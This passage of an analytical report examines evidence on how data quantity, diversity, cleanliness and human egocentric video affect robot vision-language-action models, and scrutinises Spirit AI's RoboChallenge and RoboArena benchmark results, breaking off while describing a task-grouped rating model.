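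On the full test of 100 tasks, the best version of LingBot-VLA completed only 17% of attempts after pre-training on 20,000 hours of data and 130 demonstrations per task on each robot. π0.5 completed 13%. A successor, LingBot-VLA 2.0, used about 60,000 hours of data, including 10,000 hours of egocentric video. But *From Foundation to Application* (2026), the paper on that model, also describes new data processing and a new component that predicts future scenes, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of more data.

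*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a Xiaomi model pre-trained on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings made in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. To save computing, Xiaomi ran its controlled test on about 20,000 of those hours. It pre-trained models on different shares of this data, gave each the same further training on robot data, then tested them on putting away shoes, packing bags, and tidying tables and sofas in unfamiliar rooms.

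Without the gripper data, the robot succeeded in 26% of attempts. Success rose to 53% with 2,500 hours of the data, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. The gain was largest for shoes, where success rose from zero to 75%. Doubling the size of the model from about 5 billion to 10 billion weights added 4 percentage points overall, so the amount of data probably limited performance more than model size did.

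The failure rate fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, or by about 19% with each doubling. If that continued up to the million hours that Spirit AI wants to collect, the failure rate on these four tasks would drop to around 8%. That is a long extrapolation, but it shows why investors might pay for a much bigger dataset. The test varied the number of hours but did not control for variety, and a larger share of Xiaomi's recordings would normally include more rooms too.

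Comparing these results on the same scale gives a rough idea of which kind of growth helps. The AgiBot figure comes from a power law with an exponent of −0.08, which Shi and colleagues fitted to their own data.

| What doubled | Fall in error or failures per doubling | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Environments, pouring task | About 44% | Gao's group |
| Environments, mouse task | About 28% | Gao's group |
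| Hours of pre-training data | About 19% | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| Pre-training demonstrations, with variety held roughly constant | About 5% | Shi and colleagues |
| Demonstrations in the same places, beyond 800 | None | Gao's group |

The studies used different tasks, models and scoring, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, the results still suggest that collecting data in new places helps more than collecting more hours of data.

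In the main experiments of *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang and colleagues varied the design of their model and how it learned from its own attempts, not the diversity of its data. They also compared two versions of π0 pre-trained on different datasets. Physical Intelligence's own version folded shirts successfully in 93% of attempts. A model of the same design that Wang and colleagues trained on their own dataset, which was less than a twentieth of the size of Physical Intelligence's, succeeded in 64%. The datasets differed in both size and content, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity.

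### Different ways of doing the same job

Unscripted collection mainly adds variety of motions, and the evidence on whether that variety helps training is mixed. A wider range of tasks seems to help, as it did in AgiBot's experiment, but some of the differences in how people do the same task make learning harder.

Speed is the clearest example. If two operators move a slice of bread along the same path at different speeds, the fast one may reach the plate within one action chunk while the slow one is only a third of the way there. The camera images at the start are nearly the same, so the model gets conflicting examples of what to do next. Shi and colleagues argue that a model should learn different routes because they often reflect real choices, but they treat most differences in speed as noise.

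To reduce this noise, they trained a small network to predict the usual speed of movement from the camera images. A program then finds the stretch of each recording that best matches the prediction:

$$L^{*} = \arg\min_{L}\,\bigl|\,r(o_t) - v(a_{t:t+L})\,\bigr|$$

The term $r(o_t)$ is the amount of movement the network predicts for one chunk, given the images $o_t$, and $v(a_{t:t+L})$ is the amount of movement in the next $L$ steps of the recording. The program tries values of $L$ between half and one and a half times the normal chunk length, picks the best, and stretches or squeezes that part of the recording to the normal length.

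If a chunk has 60 steps and the expected movement is 9 centimetres, a fast operator who covers 12 centimetres in 60 steps reaches 9 after 45 steps, while a slow operator who covers only 6 needs 90. After the adjustment, both recordings show 9 centimetres of movement in 60 steps. A robot needs to slow down to line up a plug and pause while it pours, so the adjustment doesn't give every recording one fixed speed, though that would be simpler.

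With this correction in both pre-training and fine-tuning, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, and the score for pouring water rose from 0.20 to 0.32. Shi and colleagues calculated that the same average gain would otherwise have required 2.5 times as much pre-training data. They kept varied routes in both versions, so they did not test whether such variation helps.

In the Tsinghua study's appendix on data collection, Gao's group similarly recommended standardizing how collectors move and how long they take, so that the dataset would contain fewer conflicting ways of doing a task. The group also told collectors to vary the gripper's starting position and add distracting objects to the scene. Varying the surroundings while keeping the motions consistent is close to the opposite of giving people a goal and letting them work in their own way.

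Spirit AI may have good reasons for changing the approach. The 2024 models each learned one short task, so they had little to gain from training on a dozen techniques. A general-purpose model has to move from one skill to the next, and recordings of isolated tasks don't show those transitions. It also has many more weights to represent different techniques. These arguments are reasonable, but the 2024 results don't support them, and Spirit AI's January experiment is the only one here that directly compares scripted and unscripted collection.

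Unscripted sessions are also harder to label, because nobody wrote down in advance what the collector would do. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a program cuts each recording into pieces of equal length, and a vision-language model describes how the grippers and objects changed in each piece, for example that a cup moved from the table to the shelf. The robot model then learns which movements produce the described change. Xiaomi labelled all 100,000 hours in roughly two weeks. For the later training stage, people segmented the recordings by task so that the model could also learn to follow ordinary instructions.

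Software can therefore partly clean dirty data after collection. A company could let people work naturally, then even out their speeds and label the results automatically, so that its training data would be fairly clean.

### Mistakes

These studies give the least support for including errors in training data, even though errors are what Han described when he explained "dirty data" in July. None of the studies compares datasets that differ only in whether they include dropped bottles and failed grasps.

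A recording of someone dropping a bottle and picking it up again shows a robot how to recover, but imitation learning also trains it to drop the bottle. A developer could remove the drop and keep the recovery, though this requires careful curation.

Most developers try to remove errors from their recordings. For each task in their test, Wu and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations and kept the best 130, ranked by how completely, smoothly and correctly the operator had done the job. Reviewers also discarded recordings with stray objects in view. Xiaomi's developers removed idle stretches from the robot data in the later training stage. The Tsinghua group said about 10% of its recordings were unusable, in a discussion of its tracking software's problems in places with too little visual detail. None of the three groups trained a second model on the unfiltered recordings, so their practices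 are better evidence of what experienced developers believe than of whether filtering works.

Shi and colleagues recount one case in which removing data helped. OpenVLA, an earlier open model, performed better after its developers dropped a dataset called DROID. This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that more diverse data is better, because DROID's makers aimed for variety and recorded in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. The harm could have come from the data's quality, from differences in its cameras and movements, or from a model that couldn't learn so much variety. The result doesn't show which, but it shows that adding varied data can make a model worse.

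Developers can also keep all the recordings but weight some more heavily in training. Shi and colleagues cite work by Hejna and co-authors on choosing these weights automatically for large robot datasets. For Spirit AI, this would be a compromise between accepting every recording and discarding the untidy ones.

Robots can learn from mistakes more directly through reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues tested on shirt folding. The robot succeeded in 86% of attempts with reinforcement learning guided by similar examples from expert demonstrations, compared with 71% when extra human demonstrations replaced reinforcement learning. Using reinforcement learning without the expert examples lowered the success rate to 21% and made the robot's behavior unstable.

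The gain from 71% to 86% is only two more folded shirts, since the paper reports 14 trials for this task. The fall to 21% is much harder to attribute to luck. Unsuccessful attempts helped only when the algorithm also had clean demonstrations to keep the model close to good behavior. This is a reason to collect both kinds of data and not to treat clean data as an enemy.

### Getting more from less data

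Other researchers have reached good results with smaller or more uniform datasets, which weakens the case that a large, messy collection is necessary. Shi and colleagues compared two versions of a model called RDT. One was trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from 22 types of robot, and the other on recordings from a single type of AgiBot robot. They fine-tuned both on another company's robot with 100 demonstrations per task.

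The AgiBot version scored 0.43 on average and the mixed-data version 0.38, with the AgiBot version ahead on four of five tasks. The gap is about as large as its uncertainty, so the safest conclusion is that the uniform dataset did no worse. In simulation, the mixed-data version was slightly ahead with 125 demonstrations per task, level at 250, and behind with more, even though its pre-training had included the simulated robot. AgiBot has a commercial interest in this result because it collects this kind of consistent data. The datasets also differ in many other ways, including how carefully people collected them.

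Nikolov and colleagues replaced robot recordings with a different kind of data. They reasoned that most VLA models start from a vision-language model trained on flat images, which teach it little about distance, so VLA models have to learn three-dimensional geometry from expensive robot demonstrations. The team taught its model, SPEAR-1, this geometry first.

They took about 200,000 ordinary images of activities such as cooking and bicycle repair. One existing AI model found and named the objects in each image, another traced their outlines, and a third estimated the 3D position of every visible point. A program used these results to generate questions and answers about, for example, the distance between two objects or the corners of a box around one of them. The vision-language model learned to answer these questions before it learned any robot movements.

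The finished model matched π0.5 on a robot arm in unfamiliar surroundings, without extra training for those surroundings and with only a twentieth as many robot demonstrations. Its robot data came from 24 different datasets, so the result doesn't show that uniform data is better. It shows that the content of pre-training can matter more than the number of recorded movements, and that robots can learn some of what huge collections of demonstrations teach them from cheaper sources. Spirit AI may not need to pay contractors to teach its models to judge distances.

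## Controlled experiments on human video and wearable sensors

SPEAR-1 learned from ordinary photographs where objects are. Spirit AI also makes the more ambitious claim that a robot can learn how to move from recordings of people made with no robot present. In its February release, Spirit AI said that using such data put it on the same path as Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence.

Spirit AI does not appear to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of human data on its own models. The closest substitute is a 2025 study from Gao's group at Tsinghua. The other experiments come from outside laboratories that used their own robots and recordings, so they can show whether the approach works, but not whether Spirit AI's version works.

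### Learning to unscrew a bottle cap from people

Suppose a developer has ten hours of first-person video of people unscrewing bottle caps and wants a robot hand to do the same. The developer can use the video in three main ways.

**Turning hand movements into robot movements.** Software estimates the positions of the person's wrist and finger joints in every frame. A program then looks for the robot joint angles that best reproduce the hand's pose, typically by solving something like

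$$q^{*} = \arg\min_{q} \sum_i \lVert p_i(q) - h_i \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the estimated position of a point on the person's hand, such as the tip of the thumb, and $p_i(q)$ is the position of the matching point on the robot's hand when its joints are at angles $q$. The program considers only angles that the robot can reach. The result is an artificial recording of the robot closing its fingers on the cap, turning, letting go, turning back and closing them again. The model trains on it as if it came from teleoperation. But if the software's estimate of the person's thumb position is off by a centimetre, the robot's thumb may miss the cap.

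**Learning to predict, then adding robot control.** This needs no estimate of the hand. In one version, a network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, called a latent action, and a second network has to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

$$z = E(o_t, o_{t+k}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+k} = D(o_t, z)$$

One code might come to represent a cap that has turned slightly further. According to Kadam and Parsa, a small decoder, which must be trained on robot recordings, later maps the codes to real robot movements. Other versions predict future images or compact descriptions of them. Any video will work, including video from the internet. But nothing forces the code to represent the hand, so it may instead capture a shadow or a shaking camera.

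**Mixing human and robot recordings in one training run.** The robot recordings might show the robot lifting bottles and turning knobs, but never unscrewing a cap. The hope is that the model learns from them how its own hand works, and from the people how a cap comes off. The developer has to choose how much each source counts. Gao's group used

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{human}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{N_{\text{human}}}{N_{\text{human}} + N_{\text{robot}}}$$

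where $N$ is the number of recordings. With 1,705 human and 1,508 robot recordings, $\alpha$ is 0.53, so each robot recording counts slightly more than a human one and the two sources have equal weight overall.

Developers often combine the methods, for example by estimating hand movements first and then mixing the results with robot data.

### Gao's group found that robot data was essential

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MotionTrans*, with Gao as corresponding author, tested whether a robot could do tasks that only people had demonstrated. People wearing a virtual-reality headset recorded 15 tasks, and teleoperators recorded 15 different ones on a robot arm with a dexterous hand. A program slowed the human movements down by a factor of 2.25, because people work much faster than the robot safely could. The robot then attempted 13 of the human-only tasks ten times each. (Its hand was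 physically unable to do the other two.)

The success rate averaged about 20%. Across the two kinds of model tested, nine tasks had at least one success. Most of these tasks were simple, such as putting an orange in a bucket. When the researchers left out the robot recordings, the success rate was 0% on every task and the robot moved more or less at random.

In a smaller test, a robot had to put bread in a bucket, a task that only people had demonstrated. A model trained on the human recordings alone never succeeded. Adding robot recordings of bread being placed on a tall platform raised the success rate to 30%, and adding a second, lower target raised it to 40%. With the full dataset, it reached 80%. The robot recordings never showed the bucket, but they seem to have made the human recordings usable.

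Yuan and colleagues also gave the model a few robot demonstrations of each human task. Pretraining on the mixed human and robot data raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points over training on these demonstrations alone. Pretraining on only human data helped when there were five robot demonstrations per task, but not when there were 20. On average, pretraining on robot data from other tasks worked better than pretraining on human data from the same tasks.

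That result raises doubts about Spirit AI's plan to pre-train on human data. However, the study had fewer than 2,000 human recordings, and the company is betting that much more data will produce different results.

### Physical Intelligence: human data helps a model that already knows robots

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether human recordings become useful only after a model has had broad training on robots. The researchers, from Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech, collected just 14 hours of human data from people who wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist. The wearers repeated each task and kept their hands in view, much as teleoperators would, so the data was clean by Spirit AI's definition.

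The researchers represented each hand as the position and angle of a single gripper. They did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the model learned when to grip from robot data alone. They fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mixture of the human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. They trained a second model on only the robot recordings. Each test included something that appeared only in the human recordings.

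| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting bottles on a spice rack | This kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | This bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, the third is a score for correctly placed items, and the last is sorting accuracy. Each experiment had between 20 and 40 attempts. With that many attempts, the spice-rack gain is unlikely to be luck. The dresser gain is about two standard errors, so it is less certain.

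To test the main hypothesis, Kareer and colleagues repeated the comparison with six starting models. One had no robot pre-training. Four were pre-trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in the company's data for the test robots. The last was pre-trained on all of that plus data from many other kinds of robot. Human recordings did not help at 0% and 25%, and they may have hurt performance on the dresser task up to the 50% level. They helped significantly at 75% and 100%, and they helped most in the model also trained on other robots' data.

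The researchers' explanation is that broad pre-training leads the model to represent a human hand and a robot gripper in similar ways. They plotted the model's internal numbers for human and robot recordings. The two sets formed separate clusters in the model without robot pre-training and overlapped more as the pre-training became more varied. This fits the explanation, though the overlap could also be a side effect of whatever improved the results.

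For the eggs and the dresser, human data was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the target robot. It was less useful for clearing the table, where the model with human data scored 25% in this comparison and the model with target-robot data scored 65%. About 400 demonstrations on a different robot arm improved performance about as much as the human data did.

The order of training in Kareer and colleagues' study limits its support for Spirit AI's approach. They added a few hours of human data to a model that had already learned from a large and varied collection of robot data. Spirit AI trains on human data first, as the broad base of its pyramid, and on robot data last. The study is good evidence that recordings of people can extend a robot's abilities to a new kitchen, but it did not test whether such recordings can replace robot pre-training.

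### EgoScale: 20,000 hours of human video first

NVIDIA ran an experiment much closer to Spirit AI's plan. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) pre-trained a VLA model on 20,854 hours of first-person video from nearly 10,000 scenes. It used the first of the three methods to convert the wearers' wrist and finger movements into robot actions.

A middle stage used about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, covering the same 344 tabletop tasks from matching camera angles. The people wore wrist trackers and gloves that measured finger positions. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the model for each test task with 100 teleoperated demonstrations, or 20 for rolling up a shirt.

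The robot, a Galaxea R1 Pro whose hands had 22 degrees of freedom, was given five tasks that most grippers could not attempt. It had to roll a shirt, separate one card from a deck, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap and transfer liquid with a syringe. Pre-training on human data raised the average task-completion score, which gives partial credit, by more than 55 percentage points over training from scratch. The full training method raised the rate of complete success by 54 percentage points. A model that had only the matched recordings from the middle stage did worse on most tasks than one that had only the large, untidy collection of video.

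Zheng and colleagues also varied the quantity of video, leaving out the middle stage. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000 and showed no sign of levelling off. The error in predicting human hand movements in unseen videos followed

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

almost perfectly. The paper defines $D$ as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. $D$ is most likely in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, or by about 0.002 with each doubling.

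The formula predicts an error of 0.003 at Spirit AI's target of a million hours, and zero at about 3 million hours. The curve therefore has to flatten somewhere, and a fit to five points cannot show where. Zheng and colleagues made no prediction beyond the range they tested. Their result is still the best public support for Spirit AI's plan, because more human video improved a real robot's performance as well as lowering prediction error.

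The researchers also tested the model on a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, like those of Spirit AI's Moz2, after adding some G1 recordings to the middle stage of training. Human pre-training raised the success rate by more than 30 points both for putting a pen in a container and for putting plates in a rack. So video of human hands can help train a three-fingered robot, at least for fairly simple grasps.

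### Human and robot data, hour for hour

*EgoScale* compares pre-training on human video with no pre-training, but a buyer of training data wants to know how human video compares with robot data. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pre-trained the same model on either 5,000 hours of first-person human video or 5,000 hours of recordings from various robots. The model predicts future video and then the movements to go with it. They fine-tuned each version on the same 1,500 AgiBot demonstrations and measured its error in predicting robot movements.

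| Pre-training | Error on the 15 fine-tuning tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| Robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| Neither (calculated from the paper's percentages) | About 0.010 | About 0.027 |

Pre-training on either human video or robot data helped on the fine-tuning tasks. On new tasks, human video cut the error by about 20% compared with robot data, which was barely better than no pre-training. Increasing the robot data from 100 to 5,000 hours didn't consistently improve results on new tasks, while adding more human video kept improving them.

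The paper's abstract makes the result sound stronger. It reports success rates on a real robot that were 52.5 and 90 points higher in a sentence about "the same amount of pretraining data", but those gains are over a model with no pre-training on robot or human data. With human pre-training, the robot succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% without it. Ma and colleagues did not report how the model pre-trained on robot data performed on the real robot, so their direct comparison of human and robot data uses only prediction error.

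The comparison also favours human video in two ways. People work faster, so 100 hours of video contained about 45,000 separate movements, compared with only 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. This is an advantage for anyone paying by the hour, but it means that the video provided more examples. The researchers also excluded the test tasks from the robot data but did not report doing so for the video, which probably included similar chores. Even so, the study seriously challenges the assumption that an hour of robot data must be worth more than an hour of human video.

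### Video without hand movements

Internet video, the bottom layer of Spirit AI's pyramid, often doesn't show the hands clearly enough to estimate their movements, so a developer may have to train without those estimates. The evidence for training this way is weaker.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, presented by Lin, Arora and colleagues at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, is the largest test of what to mix with robot data. They trained 89 models and ran them 58,000 times in simulation and 2,835 times on a real robot with two Franka arms. Each model learned from up to 523 hours of data from the target robot. The baseline used only that data, while the other models also trained on additions such as image-and-text data, recordings from other robots, or 2,271 hours of first-person video.

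The researchers used the human video in two ways. The first was to convert it into latent actions. Adding these to a single training run did not help. Using them in an earlier training stage helped with new tasks, but the benefit disappeared once the model also had plenty of data from other robots. Latent actions helped mainly when there was little data from the target robot.

For the second, an AI model wrote descriptions of the movements in each video, and the robot model learned to produce these descriptions. This improved its performance on new tasks, in altered surroundings, and in following instructions, especially about objects that were not in the robot data. Its performance on tasks it had already trained on did not change significantly. In the bottle example, the video would help the robot recognise an unfamiliar bottle and understand the request to open it more than it would help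 the robot turn the cap.

Lin and colleagues named estimated hand movements, the method behind *EgoScale*, as a promising next step but did not test them, so the two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that video is much more useful for training robots when the hands are well tracked, which is an argument for paying people to wear devices.

A smaller example is more encouraging about prediction. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) learned to predict a compact description of the future scene as well as the robot's movements, which allowed it to learn from video without action labels. On a GR-1 humanoid, it succeeded in picking up and placing ten unfamiliar objects 15% of the time, and 55% after further training that included human videos of those objects. NVIDIA said the method also used a minimal number of robot demonstrations. Some of the 40-point gain may have come from these, since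 NVIDIA gave no result for a model trained on them without human video. According to Kadam and Parsa, the later version N1.7 used 20,000 hours of first-person video.

### How much robot data was left

None of these experiments produced a useful robot from human recordings alone, but the amount of robot data they needed varied enormously.

| Study | Human data | Robot data still used | Robot and hand | Main measure |
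|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,705 recordings | 1,508 recordings | Franka arm, hand with 6 degrees of freedom | Completed tasks |
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours | π0.5's full robot pre-training, plus similar tasks | ARX arms with grippers, fixed and mobile | Completed tasks |
| Zheng and colleagues | About 20,900 hours | 4 hours, plus 20–100 demonstrations per task | Galaxea R1 Pro, 22-degree hands; Unitree G1, three fingers | Both |
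| Ma and colleagues | 5,000 hours | 1,500 demonstrations | Two-armed AgiBot | Prediction error |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,271 hours | Up to 523 hours, plus other robots' data | Two Franka arms | Completed tasks |
| NVIDIA | Not given | A mixed robot dataset, plus a few demonstrations | GR-1 humanoid | Completed tasks |

Data from the handheld grippers in Xiaomi's test falls between human and robot data, because people hold the grippers but the grippers move like a robot's. The test also included further training on robot data.

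Human data can still save a lot of money. If Spirit AI's claimed 90% saving holds for each hour, the 20,854 hours in *EgoScale* would cost as much as about 2,085 hours of teleoperation. They would save money if they improved a robot more than those 2,085 hours would. The results of Ma and colleagues suggest that they might, but only if lower prediction error leads to more completed tasks. The saving also applies only to pre-training, so a customer who wants a robot to learn 50 new jobs may still need thousands of teleoperated demonstrations.

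### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, raised a more basic objection in September 2025. He argued that collecting more video will not produce dexterous robots, because video lacks the information about touch and force that dexterity depends on.

When a bottle cap sticks, for example, a person feels it begin to slip and squeezes harder. The fingers hardly move, so a firm grip and a weak one look almost the same on video. Gao has acknowledged that unscrewing a bottle cap remains hard for robots, as one would expect if Brooks is right.

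*What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, October 2026) tested something close to his point. The researchers trained world models on up to 30,000 hours of first-person video from about 14,000 people. Given one frame and the recorded hand movements, each model generated the video that followed. The researchers then scored how closely the outlines of hands and objects matched those in the real video, on a scale where a perfect prediction would score about 0.9.

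With more data, the score for hands levelled off at about 0.8. This high score is not surprising, since the model received the hands' movements as input. The score for objects had reached 0.527 and was approaching a limit of 0.565. If the fitted curve holds, going from 30,000 hours of data to a million would add less than 0.04. In one example, the model placed the hands almost perfectly but folded the paper wrongly. A model four times larger raised the limit for objects by only 0.034, and training that concentrated on moving objects also helped a little.

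Dong and colleagues' explanation is close to Brooks's. One frame does not reveal an object's weight, friction or stiffness, the hand hides the point of contact, and forces are never visible. This is a reason to doubt that a world model like the one in Spirit v1.6 will learn physics from video. But the study measured generated images, and a robot may be able to turn a cap even if its model cannot generate an image of that action.

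*EgoScale* is the best evidence against a strict version of the objection. Its model received camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions but no touch readings, yet training on human video greatly improved its handling of cards, caps and syringes. The teleoperated demonstrations may have supplied some of the missing information. When an operator commands the fingers to close slightly past the cap's surface, the motors press on it, so the recorded command indirectly records force.

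The bottle-cap results are less impressive when examined in detail. In a harder version of the test, Zheng and colleagues gave the model one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each of three bottles. It scored 0.55, and models without either the large video collection or the middle stage failed. The paper calls this figure a success rate in one place but describes a partial-credit score in another. Under the scoring rules, a robot that grasps the bottle and turns the cap three times gets 0.6 even if it doesn't remove the cap. Typical failures included an unstable grip after the cap came off, which a sense of touch should help prevent.

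One reply to Brooks is to record touch as well. *Ego2Real* (2026) presents a method for teaching two-handed skills from first-person recordings that include touch, and *Ego2Contact* (2026) presents one for predicting touch from human video. Gloves with pressure sensors, or force sensors in a handheld gripper, could collect touch data at scale. But the robot would need matching sensors, or its model would learn to rely on readings it never receives in use. Software that predicts touch from video can't recover a force that left no visible trace.

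A direct test would train the same model on the same bottle-cap demonstrations, with and without touch readings, and compare how many caps each version removed. Neither *EgoScale* nor the other transfer experiments did this, so they do not show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from missing touch rather than hand-tracking errors or the robot's hardware.

The other reply is to let the robot learn about force by practising. A person can watch someone open a jar and still need a few tries to learn how hard to grip. Kadam and Parsa describe a reinforcement learning method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts. Its developers used it for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. RECAP could plausibly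 fill the gap Brooks identified, and it fits the top of Spirit AI's pyramid, but every hour of practice takes up a robot, an expense that human data was supposed to avoid.

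## Results on real-robot benchmarks

Spirit AI has not published an experiment on what human data adds to its models, and has relied heavily on rankings instead. Its models have come first on two real-robot benchmarks, with Spirit v1.5 leading RoboChallenge in January 2026 and Spirit v1.6 leading RoboArena in June. The RoboChallenge result stands, although the lead was small. Less than two weeks after the RoboArena result, the organisers threw out most of the comparisons behind it, and it no longer stands. In tests that other researchers published that summer, v1.5 ranked near the bottom.

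### Thirty jobs on a table

RoboChallenge lets developers control real robots over the internet. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes ten robots of four types: the UR5 and the Franka Panda, which are single arms common in laboratories; the ARX-5, a cheaper single arm; and a two-armed robot on a moving base. None is a humanoid like Spirit AI's own. Most of the team works at Dexmal, a Chinese start-up that also develops robot models, and the rest work at Hugging Face.

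RoboChallenge's first benchmark set, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth, plugging in network cables and watering a plant. RoboChallenge supplies up to 1,000 recorded demonstrations of each task. Entrants use them to fine-tune their models, either separately for each task or once for many tasks together. The robot then attempts each task ten times, for a total of 300 attempts per entry.

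Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and also earns up to ten points for progress. For opening a drawer, the robot gets two points for reaching it, three for turning the gripper towards the handle, four for pulling it open and one for returning to its starting position. It loses half a point for each retry. The two measures can differ a lot. π0.5 fully cleared a dining table in only one of ten attempts but earned 58.5% of the points, because it usually put some of the dishes and rubbish in the right place.

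Yakefu and colleagues found that the person setting out the objects can change the result considerably. They compared three kinds of tester on two tasks, and testers who had built the model got better results than the others because they learned where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the objects there. RoboChallenge now overlays a transparent picture of the correct starting scene on the live camera image, and testers move the objects until the two match. This makes the tests more repeatable, but every entrant gets the same starting scenes, so a developer could tune a model to them, though the team had not seen this happen.

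### A lead of 23 successes

In January, the news agency Xinhua reported a score of 66.09 and a success rate of 50.33% for Spirit v1.5. The previous leader, π0.5, scored 61.84 and had a success rate of 42.67%. Wall-OSS, from the Chinese company X Square Robot, had a success rate of 35.33%. With 300 attempts each, these rates correspond to 151, 128 and 106 successes.

Spirit v1.5 was therefore ahead of π0.5 by 23 successes, or 7.7 percentage points. If each attempt is like an independent coin toss, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

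$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{300}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.250+0.245}{300}} \approx 0.08$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The lead is 7.7 points, plus or minus 8, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a lead of about 16 points. If the models were equally good, a gap of this size in one direction or the other would still appear about 6% of the time.

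That calculation slightly overstates the margin of error for these 30 tasks because it ignores how much they differ in difficulty. π0.5 stacked the bowls in all ten attempts and never pressed three buttons in the right order, and results like these vary much less than coin tosses. The margin shrinks to about 6 points if we use π0.5's task-by-task results and assume that Spirit v1.5's were similarly spread out. But attempts made on the same day share the same lighting and small camera errors, which could widen the margin. Yakefu and colleagues report that even with the same model, task and objects, a success rate can swing from 0% to 100% between runs. The paper's figures for π0.5 are also inconsistent, since its task-by-task results add up to 131 successes, not 128.

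Spirit v1.5 was probably the better of the two entries on these tasks, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

### Who tuned the models

The two entries also differed in who prepared them. RoboChallenge's own staff, rather than Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned π0.5 as a baseline, training it for about a day per task on a machine with eight graphics processors. Spirit AI prepared v1.5 itself and had every reason to get the best possible result, and the rules do not limit how an entrant trains a model for an individual task.

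Fine-tuning makes a large difference on this benchmark. When a volunteer fine-tuned π0.5 on a mixture of tasks, with only about 50 demonstrations of each, its success rate was 17.67%. The staff's version had the same pre-training, but its success rate was 25 percentage points higher, a difference more than three times Spirit AI's 7.7-point lead. A few extra weeks of careful tuning could plausibly account for that lead.

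RoboChallenge's organisers also have to trust entrants. The model runs on the entrant's computer, so the organisers can't confirm which model is sending the commands, or even that no person is helping. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this and encourage entrants to release their models and code. Spirit AI did so for one task, moving objects into a box. That task is not very informative, because in the original tests CogACT, a generally much weaker model than π0.5, did better on it (60% versus 50%). Rerunning it ten times wouldn't provide much evidence either, since a model that succeeds half the time will usually succeed in anywhere from two to eight of ten attempts.

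### Blind comparisons at seven universities

RoboArena has no fixed list of tasks. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set it up with evaluators at seven academic institutions, including Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Montreal. Four of the paper's authors worked at NVIDIA, which also contributed computing. Two others, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, co-founded Physical Intelligence. Spirit AI therefore competed on a benchmark built partly by people from its two best-known American rivals.

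All the evaluators use the same equipment, known as DROID: one Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the robot. A comparison works like this:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two models. The server picks them at random and doesn't reveal their names.
2. The evaluator arranges some objects and writes an instruction, such as putting a particular item in a bowl.
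3. The robot attempts the task with one model. The evaluator puts everything back as it was and runs the other.
4. The evaluator gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why.

Evaluators often gave both models the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently. The ranking can therefore reflect differences that don't show up in a success rate, including some that wouldn't matter to a customer.

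The models must work in scenes they have never seen, without fine-tuning for the task. This is closer to Han's goal of a general-purpose robot than Table30 is. To check the method, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators try all seven models in the original pool on each of 612 tasks, 4,284 attempts in total. The blind comparisons reproduced the ranking from these attempts better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good overall ranking.

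### From preferences to a rating

The simplest way to turn these choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each robot model an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A program looks for the abilities that make the recorded choices most likely. The Elo system used in chess has the same form with different units:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

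where $R$ is the rating. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance.

Both formulas ignore the task, although two good models may be impossible to tell apart when the job is to push a block. Atreya and colleagues therefore developed a version that divides the comparisons into $T$ groups of tasks:

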